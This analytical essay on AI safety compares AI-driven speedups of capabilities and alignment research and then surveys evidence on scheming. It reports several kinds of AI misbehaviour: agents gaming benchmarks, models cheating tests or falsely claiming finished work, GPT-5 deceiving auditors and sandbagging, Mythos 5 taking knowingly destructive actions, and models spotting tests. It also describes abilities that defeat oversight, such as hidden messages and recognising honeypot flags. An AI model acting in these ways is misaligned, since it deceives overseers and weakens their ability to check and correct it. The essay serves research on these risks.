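The nearest thing to a direct measurement of c is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

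The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

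Eighty percent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation turns METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.6. These are the best public estimates of c for a leading developer in late 2026. They are not an exact match, because c compares progress with a world without AI help and METR's baseline period already included a little AI help.

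Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for the 80%, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped outsiders estimate the speedup ratio.

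Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. If so, c could be lower for the messier abilities that matter most for research and scheming.

The estimate also depends on when the analyst says the slow period ended and the fast one began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an extreme example using Anthropic's figures from April 2026, when its Mythos Preview model scored far above the trend. Growth sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the fast period began with the release of Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. METR had about six more months of models, so its estimate should be steadier.

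Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period starts around then too, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier speedup.

### Did AI cause it, or computing power?

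METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes much of it to growth in the computing power used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, because ideas are of little use until someone tests them. After accounting for the growth in computing power for experiments, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

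Greenblatt's formula shows how this could happen. If research labour and computing power for experiments both triple, progress becomes three times as fast, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain under the formula's exponents, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI would then make progress about 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.7 times.

The source of the speedup hardly affects the length of the window, because stronger successors arrive just as soon whether AI labour or extra chips produced them. Kwa gives an example in which AI labour doubles the pace of AI research while the company's computing power grows eightfold over two years. Research then goes 5.1 times faster than before, ignoring any slowdown as new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the window span by c = 2, the speedup from AI labour alone, would make the window look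 more than twice as long as it was.

Tadepalli concludes that if experiments need scarce chips, a government or company could slow capabilities research by restricting its computing power, even with very good AI researchers. This restriction would improve the speedup ratio only if alignment research could manage with fewer chips.

### How fast must researchers be working?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate the increase in research labour, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Because bigger training runs supply part of that progress, the rate at which researchers find better methods must have risen by more, perhaps 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also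 uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. This brings her estimate to about 10 times, which happens to be close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

Others get very different answers to the same question:

| Source | Research labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | about 8 times |
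| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic in April 2026, as Greenblatt reads it | about 40 times |

The last figure comes from a statement that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain Anthropic was seeing at the time, which its staff reported as fourfold. If METR is right that progress doubled within months, either researchers sped up enormously or this estimate was far too high.

Forecasts made earlier in 2026 were mostly too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic's estimates rose through the year. In April it said the speedup was "well short" of a doubling, and in August it wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports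 that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought it plausible the true figure was higher.

Anthropic's safety policy also treats a doubling as the point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra thinks the company has already passed that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

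### How automation could turn into a takeoff

A constant speedup of 1.7 would shorten the window by only about 40%. Forecasters expect the speedup to rise as the AIs doing the research improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

Suppose that each advance doubles the amount of research AI can do, and that the first advance takes 12 months. If the next one needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes 9 months, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months, and progress slows down even though the AIs are better. In general, progress accelerates as long as the amount of research each advance needs grows more slowly than the AIs' ability to do it.

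A shortage of computing power moves that line. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with a fixed supply of chips multiplies research progress by only 1.46. An advance that needs 1.5 times as much research as the last will then take slightly longer, and an explosion turns into steady progress:

| | First advance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months |
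| Each needs 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| Each needs 1.5 times as much, with chips for experiments fixed | 12 months | 12.3 months | 12.6 months |

The supply of chips isn't fixed. Kwa writes that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research progress by about 1.6 a year. In the bottom row of the table, that would be enough to restart the acceleration.

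METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, although Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### How long would the takeoff period last?

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the "Automated Coder", an AI that can do all of a leading company's software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An intermediate milestone is AI that can do all of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The group currently estimates that takeoff would last about 1.5 years if developers went at full speed.

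The takeoff period is different from the early trustworthy window. AI could become useful for alignment research before it can do all of a company's coding, and it could start scheming well before or after it outperforms every expert. The 1.5 years is also calendar time that already includes the speedup from AI, so dividing it by c would count that speedup twice.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI progress would speed up after AI has fully automated AI research, counting only gains from better software. They give about a 60% chance that this automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These outcomes correspond to c averaging above 3 and above 10, respectively,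 for a year.

The two forecasts are closer than they may look, because Forethought's starts later, after AI has taken over choosing experiments as well as coding. It therefore leaves out what may be the slowest part of the period the AI Futures Project covers. In April, Greenblatt's median forecasts put about a year between the Automated Coder and AI that matches humans at AI research.

Some people now expect all of this to come sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have nearly automated it by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that research won't slow down as ideas get harder to find or chips run short.

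Sceptics think a shortage of chips will limit how much AI speeds up research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions several researchers who have written about this bottleneck, including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. In Greenblatt's formula, extra labour can always partly make up for a lack of chips, so ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the research progress. If extra labour is instead of little use without more chips, one common version of that assumption implies that ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the research progress, and that no amount of labour can give more than 2 times. If bigger training runs still supply a third of overall progress, c can't go above about 1.7 unless the company buys more chips for experiments.

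Past data don't settle which picture is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the staff and computing power of four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily substitute for computing power in their basic analysis, but hardly at all when they accounted for frontier experiments growing along with the models.

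METR's results don't settle it either, because a c of 1.7 is just what the sceptical version allows, and Anthropic was probably adding chips for experiments at the same time. A sceptic could accept METR's doubling and agree with Tadepalli that the chips caused much of it. The test is whether progress keeps accelerating when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Companies could make this easier to judge by publishing figures on how they use their computing power and how their researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues ask.

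### What different speedups mean for the window

A window with a span of two years, the value in the earlier examples, would last for very different lengths of time at different speeds:

| Capabilities speedup | Why it might be about this high | Window lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Scarce chips keep c close to its 2026 level | 16 months |
| 3 | Forethought gives more than even odds that research automation goes at least this fast for a year | 8 months |
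| 10 | Forethought gives about a one in five chance of at least this | 2.4 months |

The low value is the least reliable because it is below METR's central estimate for a company whose AI cannot yet do research on its own. For it to hold, c would have to stop growing almost immediately. The high value applies only if AI has taken over nearly all of the research, which might not happen until after the window has closed.

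If the window opens around now, c would more likely rise as developers cross it. If c grew exponentially with capability, from 2 at the start to 10 at the end, developers would cross the same two-year span in about six months, taking 4.1 months for the first half and 1.8 for the second.

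## Does alignment research speed up as much?

AI probably makes capability progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. To keep pace, the company's alignment research would also have to go 1.7 times as fast, and a plan that needs a speedup ratio of 5 would require it to go 8.5 times as fast. Nobody has published a measurement of the alignment speedup, a, at any company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that it is unclear even whether safety teams gain as much productivity from AI as other teams do. The available evidence is less direct and consists of arguments about what alignment research is like, one forecast, and a few experiments in which AI agents did some of the work.

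### Why alignment research might lag

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds, according to how people tell good work from bad.

Some research tries to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. Capabilities researchers have many such numbers, and alignment researchers have some, including how often a model flatters its users, cheats on tests or gives in to a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around its safeguards). Developers can train an AI directly to improve a number, or let agents try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever scores best.

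Much of alignment research is closer to ordinary experimental science. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work in physics and biology. He also expects companies to work hard to automate it, because it is valuable in every science. Capabilities research also involves a good deal of this work, so any lag here should be modest.

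The remaining kind is conceptual research, such as working out how a future AI might fail or what evidence would show that a model isn't scheming. No experiment settles these questions before developers have to act on the answers, so people can only think and argue about them, and judging by philosophy and futurism, they often keep disagreeing. Carlsmith worries most about automating this kind of research, although he also sees reasons it might be easier. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds frontier models decent at philosophy.

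Alignment researchers also have trouble getting feedback that is both direct and safe, as Griffin, of the UK's AI Security Institute, explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A company can test whether an AI makes good research decisions by letting it make some and seeing whether the company's models improve. Testing just as directly whether a method aligns a superintelligence would require building one, and a failure could be irreversible. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on safer, indirect tests, as drug developers do when they test a drug in a petri dish, and the results may not predict whether a method would work on a superintelligence.

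The shortage of training data probably matters most for conceptual work. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research and few experts who can grade new work. Where there is a metric, the score can partly make up for the lack of examples and graders.

Automating any job takes a lot of tedious, job-specific work on tools and training, and companies will do that work first for jobs that make money. They have good reason to fix a coding agent that cheats on tests, because it annoys customers, but much less commercial reason to study how a future model might deceive them.

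### Why alignment research might lead

The best reason to expect alignment research to speed up more than capabilities research is that it is limited more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of computing power. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Copies of an AI model can fill that gap. In capabilities research, extra workers would often have to wait for computing power.

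Under Greenblatt's formula for capabilities research, ten times the research labour makes overall capability progress 2.7 times as fast if the supply of chips is fixed. If alignment research depends more on labour, with an exponent of, say, 0.8 instead of 0.55, the same increase would make it 6.3 times as fast, for a speedup ratio of 2.3.

That assumes AI multiplies useful labour by as much in alignment as in capabilities. If it multiplies alignment labour by only 3.5, because more of the work is conceptual, alignment research goes about 2.7 times as fast and no longer has an advantage.

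Alignment research may not always need so little computing power, either. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turned out to produce schemers, researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, which would quickly require a lot of chips.

### A forecast for ten research areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner tries to weigh these considerations against each other. Wehner forecasts the order in which ten areas of research will reach a tenfold speedup, meaning that AI lets a field make as much progress in one year as it would make in ten years with current tools.

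Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 (easiest to speed up) on seven factors and took a weighted average. The ratings combine Wehner's judgement, based partly on skimming papers, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | 7.35 |
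| AI control (limiting the harm AIs could do if they tried) | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 5.53 | Generating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AIs whose work is hard to check) | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

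Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The fifth, pre-training algorithms, scores lower than three of the safety areas because progress there depends heavily on computing power.

Averaging Wehner's ratings factor by factor shows where the capabilities lead of 1.24 points comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on capabilities lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
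| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Short of labour more than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Little to lose from scheming AIs | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

The two factors Wehner weighted most heavily nearly cancel out, because capabilities research has much clearer feedback but alignment research depends much less on chips. Most of the lead comes from the factors with less weight.

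One of those is the risk that scheming AIs will sabotage safety research, which doesn't apply inside the early trustworthy window. Without that factor, the gap narrows to 0.94, and testing for dangerous capabilities draws level with post-training methods. Other changes to the weights matter more:

| Weights | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| As Wehner set them | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| All seven equal | 4.34 | 7.02 |
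| No scheming factor | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| No scheming factor, no labour-or-compute factor | 4.23 | 7.17 |
| No scheming factor, labour-or-compute weight doubled | 6.03 | 5.90 |
| No scheming factor, no feedback factor | 6.27 | 5.83 |

So the forecast holds unless feedback matters much less than Wehner thinks, or the shortage of chips matters nearly twice as much. Giving feedback no weight at all would be strange. Giving chips more weight is easier to defend, because Tadepalli attributes so much of Anthropic's acceleration to computing power. But Wehner notes that the shortage could also matter less than it seems, because extra labour can help researchers get more out of the chips they have.

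Wehner's scores only rank the fields. They don't show how far apart the speedups will be, because a point on these scales doesn't stand for any particular increase in speed. Dividing 5.21 by 6.45 to get 0.81 therefore doesn't give a forecast of the speedup ratio. When capabilities research reaches a tenfold speedup, Wehner's ordering would fit alignment research going nine times as fast, for a ratio of 0.9, or twice as fast, for a ratio of 0.2.

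The averages also count each area equally, although the alignment work a developer most needs could lie mainly in scalable oversight and alignment theory, the two lowest-scoring areas. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He left out how easily each kind of research can be done in parallel and where it has to wait for people. One reader objected that the list of capabilities areas was based on the assumption that progress will keep coming from improvements to today's language models, and not from another insight like the transformer, the design behind them. Wehner agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if that assumption proved wrong.

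### AI agents doing alignment research

Two experiments published in 2026 tested AI agents directly on alignment problems. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns a task from the unreliable answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people trying to supervise AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers.

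Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't give a value for a. The people were tuning old methods while the agents could invent new ones, and nobody knows how long people would have taken to reach 0.97. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their success may come from fitting the test.

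Success on other problems would be better evidence of real progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they applied the method in a simple way. Still, an alignment method has to work on the models a company builds before it counts towards the required work, A.

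The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to recover a hidden answer by changing the response to only one test question and checking whether the score went up.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a broader study. It includes the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, but most of it concerned small open-weight models. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, five agents running on Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

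For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the people earned $150.

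The people were at a serious disadvantage, though, because they couldn't test their ideas and improve them. For three of the seven failures, none of their ideas both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who could run the experiment would often have noticed the problem and fixed it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

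The agents needed little guidance in that search. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But in the earlier experiment, giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped a lot, because without one they all settled on similar ideas.

They relied on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same published approach. Removing the initial literature survey lowered the share of the problem they fixed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this result comes from a single run. Newer problems will have less literature to survey.

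Both experiments are alignment research in which the goal is to improve a measurable score. Anthropic calls the weak-to-strong problem "unusually well-suited to automation", and the later study's title similarly uses the word "well-characterized". On problems like these, AI may already make alignment research several times faster. The resulting increase in a depends on how much of the field consists of such problems.

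### From quick experiments to slow ones

Chen and colleagues warn that the pace may not last. Their agents could try so many ideas because each trial took half an hour. Harder failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers may have to watch many such runs to measure those failures reliably. If each trial took two days, the same five agents would have finished a total of five trials in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

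In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher first estimated that better tools could make work on one research agenda 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier, even with no further progress in AI. Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The researcher had to spend more time deciding which experiments were worth running.

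The second estimate is close to the best estimate of c, which is perhaps the most encouraging comparison here. But it is one person's guess about one project, and it leaves out what better models would add.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment work by how soon he expects AI to be able to do it. In March, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified work, such as running a set of tests on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. He was less sure about open-ended technical work. He expected AI to help by a factor of about 2 in turning vague worries into precise questions, with no big jump for at least 18 months. An example of this work is defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it. A deceptively aligned model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The last task he expected AI to be able to do was deciding which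 research matters.

Africa thinks a lack of precise questions holds up most of the research agendas he has in mind. If researchers split their time equally between running well-specified experiments and formulating questions, AI that makes the experiments 50 times faster and the formulating twice as fast speeds up their work 3.8 times overall. If the experiments were instant, the overall speedup would be 4.

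A speedup of 3.8 is well above 1.7, but AI that good at running experiments would also have raised c. If c reached 10, the ratio would be about 0.4.

These estimates are from early 2026, before several generations of stronger models. Africa himself lists developments that could quickly make them wrong, such as new methods for checking alignment claims or a general improvement in reasoning that also produces good research judgement.

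### Errors that reviewers miss

The analysis so far counts all finished alignment research as progress. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute, argues that much of the alignment research AIs produce may be wrong in ways nobody notices, even if the AIs aren't scheming.

One plan is for each AI to help produce the research showing that its successor isn't scheming. People combine that research into an overall probability that this is true. If that probability looks high enough, the successor takes over and helps assess the next AI. An error in the assessment can put a scheming AI in charge of alignment research while everyone believes the plan is working.

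Human researchers make mistakes too, and mistakes at the same rate would cancel out of a. So the argument depends on AI's mistakes being harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect this besides the one mentioned earlier, that training for human approval leaves the mistakes people overlook:

- AIs make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, and similar leaks could happen in places where no reviewer would think to look.
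- Copies of one model share the same training, and so tend to share the same blind spots.
- AIs produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between results become harder to trace.
- Aligning a superintelligence may take arguments that people can't follow at all.

Shared blind spots can do great damage even if most of the research is sound. If ten studies each had a one in three chance of missing a scheming model, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten relied on an assumption about how models behave that had a 10% chance of being false, and all would fail if it were false, the chance would be more than 1 in 10. A thousand more studies based on the same assumption wouldn't bring it below 1 in 10.

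Most sciences eventually correct such errors. Physicists believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes the error could be the release of a misaligned AI.

All of this makes measured output a poor guide to a. Suppose AI agents let a developer finish alignment projects ten times as fast as before, with c at 5 and a window span of two years. By its own count, the developer will get four years of alignment work done before the window closes. But if a quarter of the results contain errors that human researchers wouldn't have made, and another quarter build on those results, half the work is worthless. The true speedup is then 5, and the developer gets only two years of work done. If it needed three, it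 would expect to have a year more than necessary but would end up a year short.

Errors in capabilities research are less likely to stay hidden than errors in alignment research, because a bad idea tends to produce a worse model. Measuring by output therefore probably inflates a more than c, which would make the ratio look better than it is.

We don't know how large the correction should be, and the made-up figure of a quarter in this example could easily be too high. Bowkis and colleagues point to some worrying behaviour in models from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. But people caught these failures fairly easily, and impossible tasks are an extreme case.

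One reader of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* thinks the main harm will be lost productivity rather than false confidence. People will notice that some AI research is poor without knowing which, so they will trust all of it less. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This is a plausible account of how careful reviewers behave, and their caution makes unpleasant surprises less likely. The lost productivity still lowers *a*, though, because a result that nobody dares to rely on doesn't bring the required work any closer to completion.

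Another reader thought the criticism missed the more ambitious hope for automated alignment, which is that AIs will build a whole theory of alignment and not just assess the next model. Such a theory might depend less on piecing together correlated evidence, but people would have to check a lot of conceptual work, the kind of work they find hardest to judge.

### Raising alignment's speedup relative to capabilities

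The most obvious remedy is better metrics. Wehner wants safety researchers to turn more of their problems into scores that can be improved, for example by building small models with known flaws for testing detection methods, or simulated contests between AIs and the people guarding against them. With the scheming factor left out, safety research would match capabilities research in Wehner's forecast if its average rating for feedback rose from 3.4 to about 6.5. That is a large increase, but still below the 7.5 for capabilities research. Wen and colleagues also see better metrics as a priority, and expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing good tests of them.

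AI can help write those tests too, but if an agent invents a flawed metric, all the research that optimises for it inherits the flaw. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a system in which an agent designs benchmarks that other agents find hard, and the easiest way for it to succeed is to write impossible questions. The system uses an AI judge to look for such problems, as well as extra test-takers whose results the designer never sees. Neither check can establish whether a solvable benchmark measures what matters for alignment.

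Bowkis and colleagues see two options for work that can't be reduced to a number. Developers could train AIs on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of past experiments, and hope that the skill carries over. Or they could use scalable oversight, for instance by having AIs debate a claim so that a person has to judge only one disputed step. The first requires knowing when skills carry over, and existing versions of the second have no good way to combine evidence that shares assumptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that no frontier lab has been documented using these oversight methods in production.

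Carlsmith is more hopeful, because AI may be able to improve these methods itself. Thousands of automated researchers could test different forms of oversight, study how skills carry over and look inside models for signs of dishonesty. People judge this kind of experimental work fairly well, and the results would help them judge conceptual work. He also thinks building an AI that does expert-level alignment research may take few purely conceptual advances. But if the experimental work has to come first, most of the speedup to conceptual research arrives late, when capabilities research is also at its fastest.

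Researchers can also make more mundane improvements, such as writing detailed proposals that agents can carry out, publishing failed experiments as training data, and building tools that work with each new model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, from which another AI can predict the rest, so that people have less to check. One participant in the discussion of their paper had tried to build an interface that shows which results share a dataset or an assumption, but hadn't yet made one they found useful. Wehner is keenest on tools for automating safety research, but admits that many of them could also speed up capabilities research.

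Giving safety researchers early access to new models avoids that problem. Wehner suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The benefit depends on how often new models arrive. If each new model doubles the speed of both kinds of research and one arrives every four months, a month's delay lowers the average speed of capabilities research by an eighth and raises the ratio of safety to capabilities speed by 14%. If one arrives every two months, the ratio rises by a third. These gains are modest compared with what a company could achieve by moving computing power from capabilities to safety, which Wehner also recommends. But early access requires the company to give up less, and it gives people a month to study each model before that model starts work on its successor.

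To find out whether such measures work, companies would have to assess safety teams separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each kind of research, because randomised trials take much more effort. These would show how much faster people finish their work, but not how much of it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help estimate this, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. The share they missed would give a rough idea of how much to reduce the measured speedup, if the planted errors were as hard to spot as the ones AIs make by accident.

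## When does the window close, and can trusted AI push that point back?

The early trustworthy window ends when an AI begins making mistakes on purpose. Developers can plant errors to estimate how many honest mistakes their reviewers miss, but they can't learn from this whether the AI has begun making deliberate ones.

The window can close in two ways. AIs may develop hidden aims, or they may get so good at recognising and defeating tests that developers couldn't find a hidden aim if there were one. If only the tests have failed, the AIs may still be doing honest research, but nobody has good grounds for relying on it.

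Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and that an honest model always passes their tests. If a scheming model would fail 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 2%. If a scheming model would recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. A pass looks the same in both cases, so developers also need to know how likely a scheming model is to pass.

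The abilities that defeat tests include reasoning without writing it down, hiding messages in ordinary text, underperforming on purpose, and telling a trap from a real opportunity. More capable models will probably be better at all of these. It is less clear whether they will also be more inclined to scheme. Many bad tendencies seem to come from training tasks that people designed or graded badly, and if a model could learn from fewer examples, people could grade each one more carefully. An AI that keeps learning while in use could also start scheming after passing every test.

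### Do current models scheme?

Published tests show that models can deceive people and often detect when they are being tested, but none has shown that a current model has a consistent hidden aim of its own.

In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises not to use certain tools, and underperformed on tests to avoid losing abilities. It did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. The results therefore show that the model could scheme for a goal it had been given, but they are weaker evidence about whether it already had a hidden goal.

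In July 2026, Apollo Research reported in *Scheming research* that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This is reassuring only to the extent that those models are safe.

Developers publish system cards that report their own tests of a new model's abilities and behaviour. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models. It still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. It also often recognises tests or reasons about how it will be graded, sometimes without putting this into words.

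This makes it harder to know how often a model recognises a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Researchers can count such remarks, but the count misses any cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model recognised the test, even though recognising a test isn't scheming and an honest model could do it just as easily.

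A model that scores better on alignment can also be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic calling the model its best-aligned release to date by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often than earlier ones, but it could do more harm when it did. Later, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after companies disclosed incidents involving how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

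OpenAI is similarly cautious in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing it, the company added that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It told readers to weigh the good results against the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further, arguing that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests while only pretending to be aligned. One test is a trap built from difficult hacking problems. A model normally proves it has solved one by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI placed a second flag in the software running the test, where a model could reach it by cheating. A model that recognised the trap would leave that flag alone whether or not it was aligned.

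*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may instead be a warning sign. It also questions OpenAI's claim that Astra can't hide messages in its text, and notes that the next version, GPT-6.1, already existed.

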